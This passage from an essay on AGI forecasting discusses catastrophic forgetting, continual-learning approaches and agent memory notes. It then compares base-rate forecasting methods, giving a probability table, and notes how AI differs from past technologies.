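A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same weights serve many purposes, so training on new material can damage what the network learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three common remedies. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, restrict changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, or add new parts to the network for new skills.

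Google researchers have tried a design called Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. It improved results on several tests, but Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said it did not resolve forgetting. Google has also proposed periods of "sleep" in which a model stops taking new input, moves what it has recently learned into added modules, and practises on examples it has made up (DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*).

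In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel explains that many developers hope to avoid the problem with larger context windows, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. If six months of experience at a job fitted into the window, the model's weights would not need to change. Patel doubts that more training will close every gap, because developers make fastest progress on tasks that thousands of copies of a model can practise in parallel. They can copy a piece of software a thousand times, but they can't easily copy a real office or have a thousand agents practise on Amazon's checkout page. Money may therefore help less with tasks that are hard to copy than it did with programming.

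#### Where it stands

By the second half of 2026, AI agents learned from experience mainly through notes, which software saved as text files and inserted into the model's context when they seemed relevant. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says the results are often "janky". For example, Claude might end an answer about fruit flies by explaining how the question relates to the user's job search. These memory systems resemble the broken early version that Patel expected. The more hopeful *When Memories Get Good* argues that models are getting better at using such notes, and that this improvement alone will make a form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

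Updating a model's weights lets it keep learning for a while. Patel (2026) interviewed three researchers at smaller AI companies in September for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, Charlie O'Neill, said that two common training methods still cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, so developers have to start over with a new one. The three researchers expected companies to release new models every week, then every day, then every hour, and thought continual learning would only really be solved at that point.

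Investors are still funding other approaches. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up that retrains models on customer feedback, raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

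With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks too optimistic. It will almost certainly miss if "solved" means that a model learns a job over several months as an employee does, though someone satisfied with useful notes could say it came true. The forecast may be only a year off if a solution comes in 2027.

#### What the two methods give

To use either method, we have to choose when the wait began. It could be 1989, when researchers described catastrophic forgetting, 2017, when the transformer was introduced, or 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and the public began to want a chatbot that learns. The table gives the chance of a solution in the next five years. Davidson's optimistic figure for AGI as a whole was an *X* of 50, so I added a column for an *X* of 10, assuming that one missing ability should be easier.

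| Start of the wait | Lindy's law | Davidson's formula, *X* = 50 | Davidson's formula, *X* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 12% | 5% | 10% |
| 2017 | 36% | 8% | 22% |
| 2022 | 56% | 9% | 28% |

The results range from 5% to 56%, and we can't use the history of other technologies to decide which row or column is right. The choice of starting date matters most with Lindy's law, while the choice of *X* matters more with Davidson's formula. Counting effort widens the range further. If researchers do as much work on the problem in the next five years as they have done since 1989, the lowest figure in the table rises from 5% to 30%.

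Patel's even odds by 2032 are near the top of this range, and the *AI 2027* writer's even odds by 2028 are above it. Both used knowledge about how models learn and how fast they were improving, which the formulas leave out. That knowledge may well be more informative than the base rate, but they drew on much the same facts and still ended up four years apart. Ord recommends a very broad probability distribution for the arrival of transformative AI, and based on the table, the same seems sensible for this one part of it.

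### How AI differs from the past cases

AGI has no agreed test, whereas vaccine developers could count infections and the Human Genome Project had a permitted error rate. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said he thinks AGI is already here, while Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term" (CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*). If Huang is right, every forecast for a later year was too pessimistic. If AGI must be able to learn a job as a person does, the same forecasts may still prove too optimistic. So a forecast ratio for AGI will depend at least as much on the definition as on the forecaster.

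The necessary steps may also be unknown. Genome researchers and solar manufacturers began with methods that worked, but AI researchers disagree about whether they have such a method. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that some researchers blame the structure of language models and others blame the way developers train them. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, thinks that scaling up language models will never produce human-level AI. Transformer notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

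If AI still lacks a basic idea, fusion and HIV vaccines may be better guides than solar power. But AI researchers can test ideas far more quickly than fusion or vaccine researchers can, and they can also use AI to look for the missing one. O'Neill said this might not be enough, because today's models may be unable to invent the methods their successors need. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took part in the same conversation, was more optimistic and thought that within three or four years AI might surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer.

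Finally, today's forecasts may already account for AI's funding, unlike the solar scenarios of 2010. When Patel gave his date, he knew that the computing power used to train the best models was growing more than fourfold a year, and he expected this growth to end around 2030 because chips, electricity and budgets would run short. He therefore thinks AGI is most likely to come this decade, with the yearly chance falling sharply afterwards. Making his date earlier because AI is well funded would count that funding twice.

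Past forecast ratios can't tell us how far to move a forecast date either. Patel's date for continual learning was seven years away when he gave it. Multiplying those seven years by 0.2, the ratio for solar power, gives late 2026. Multiplying them by 3.5, the lowest ratio that Bhabha's fusion forecast can now have, gives about 2050.
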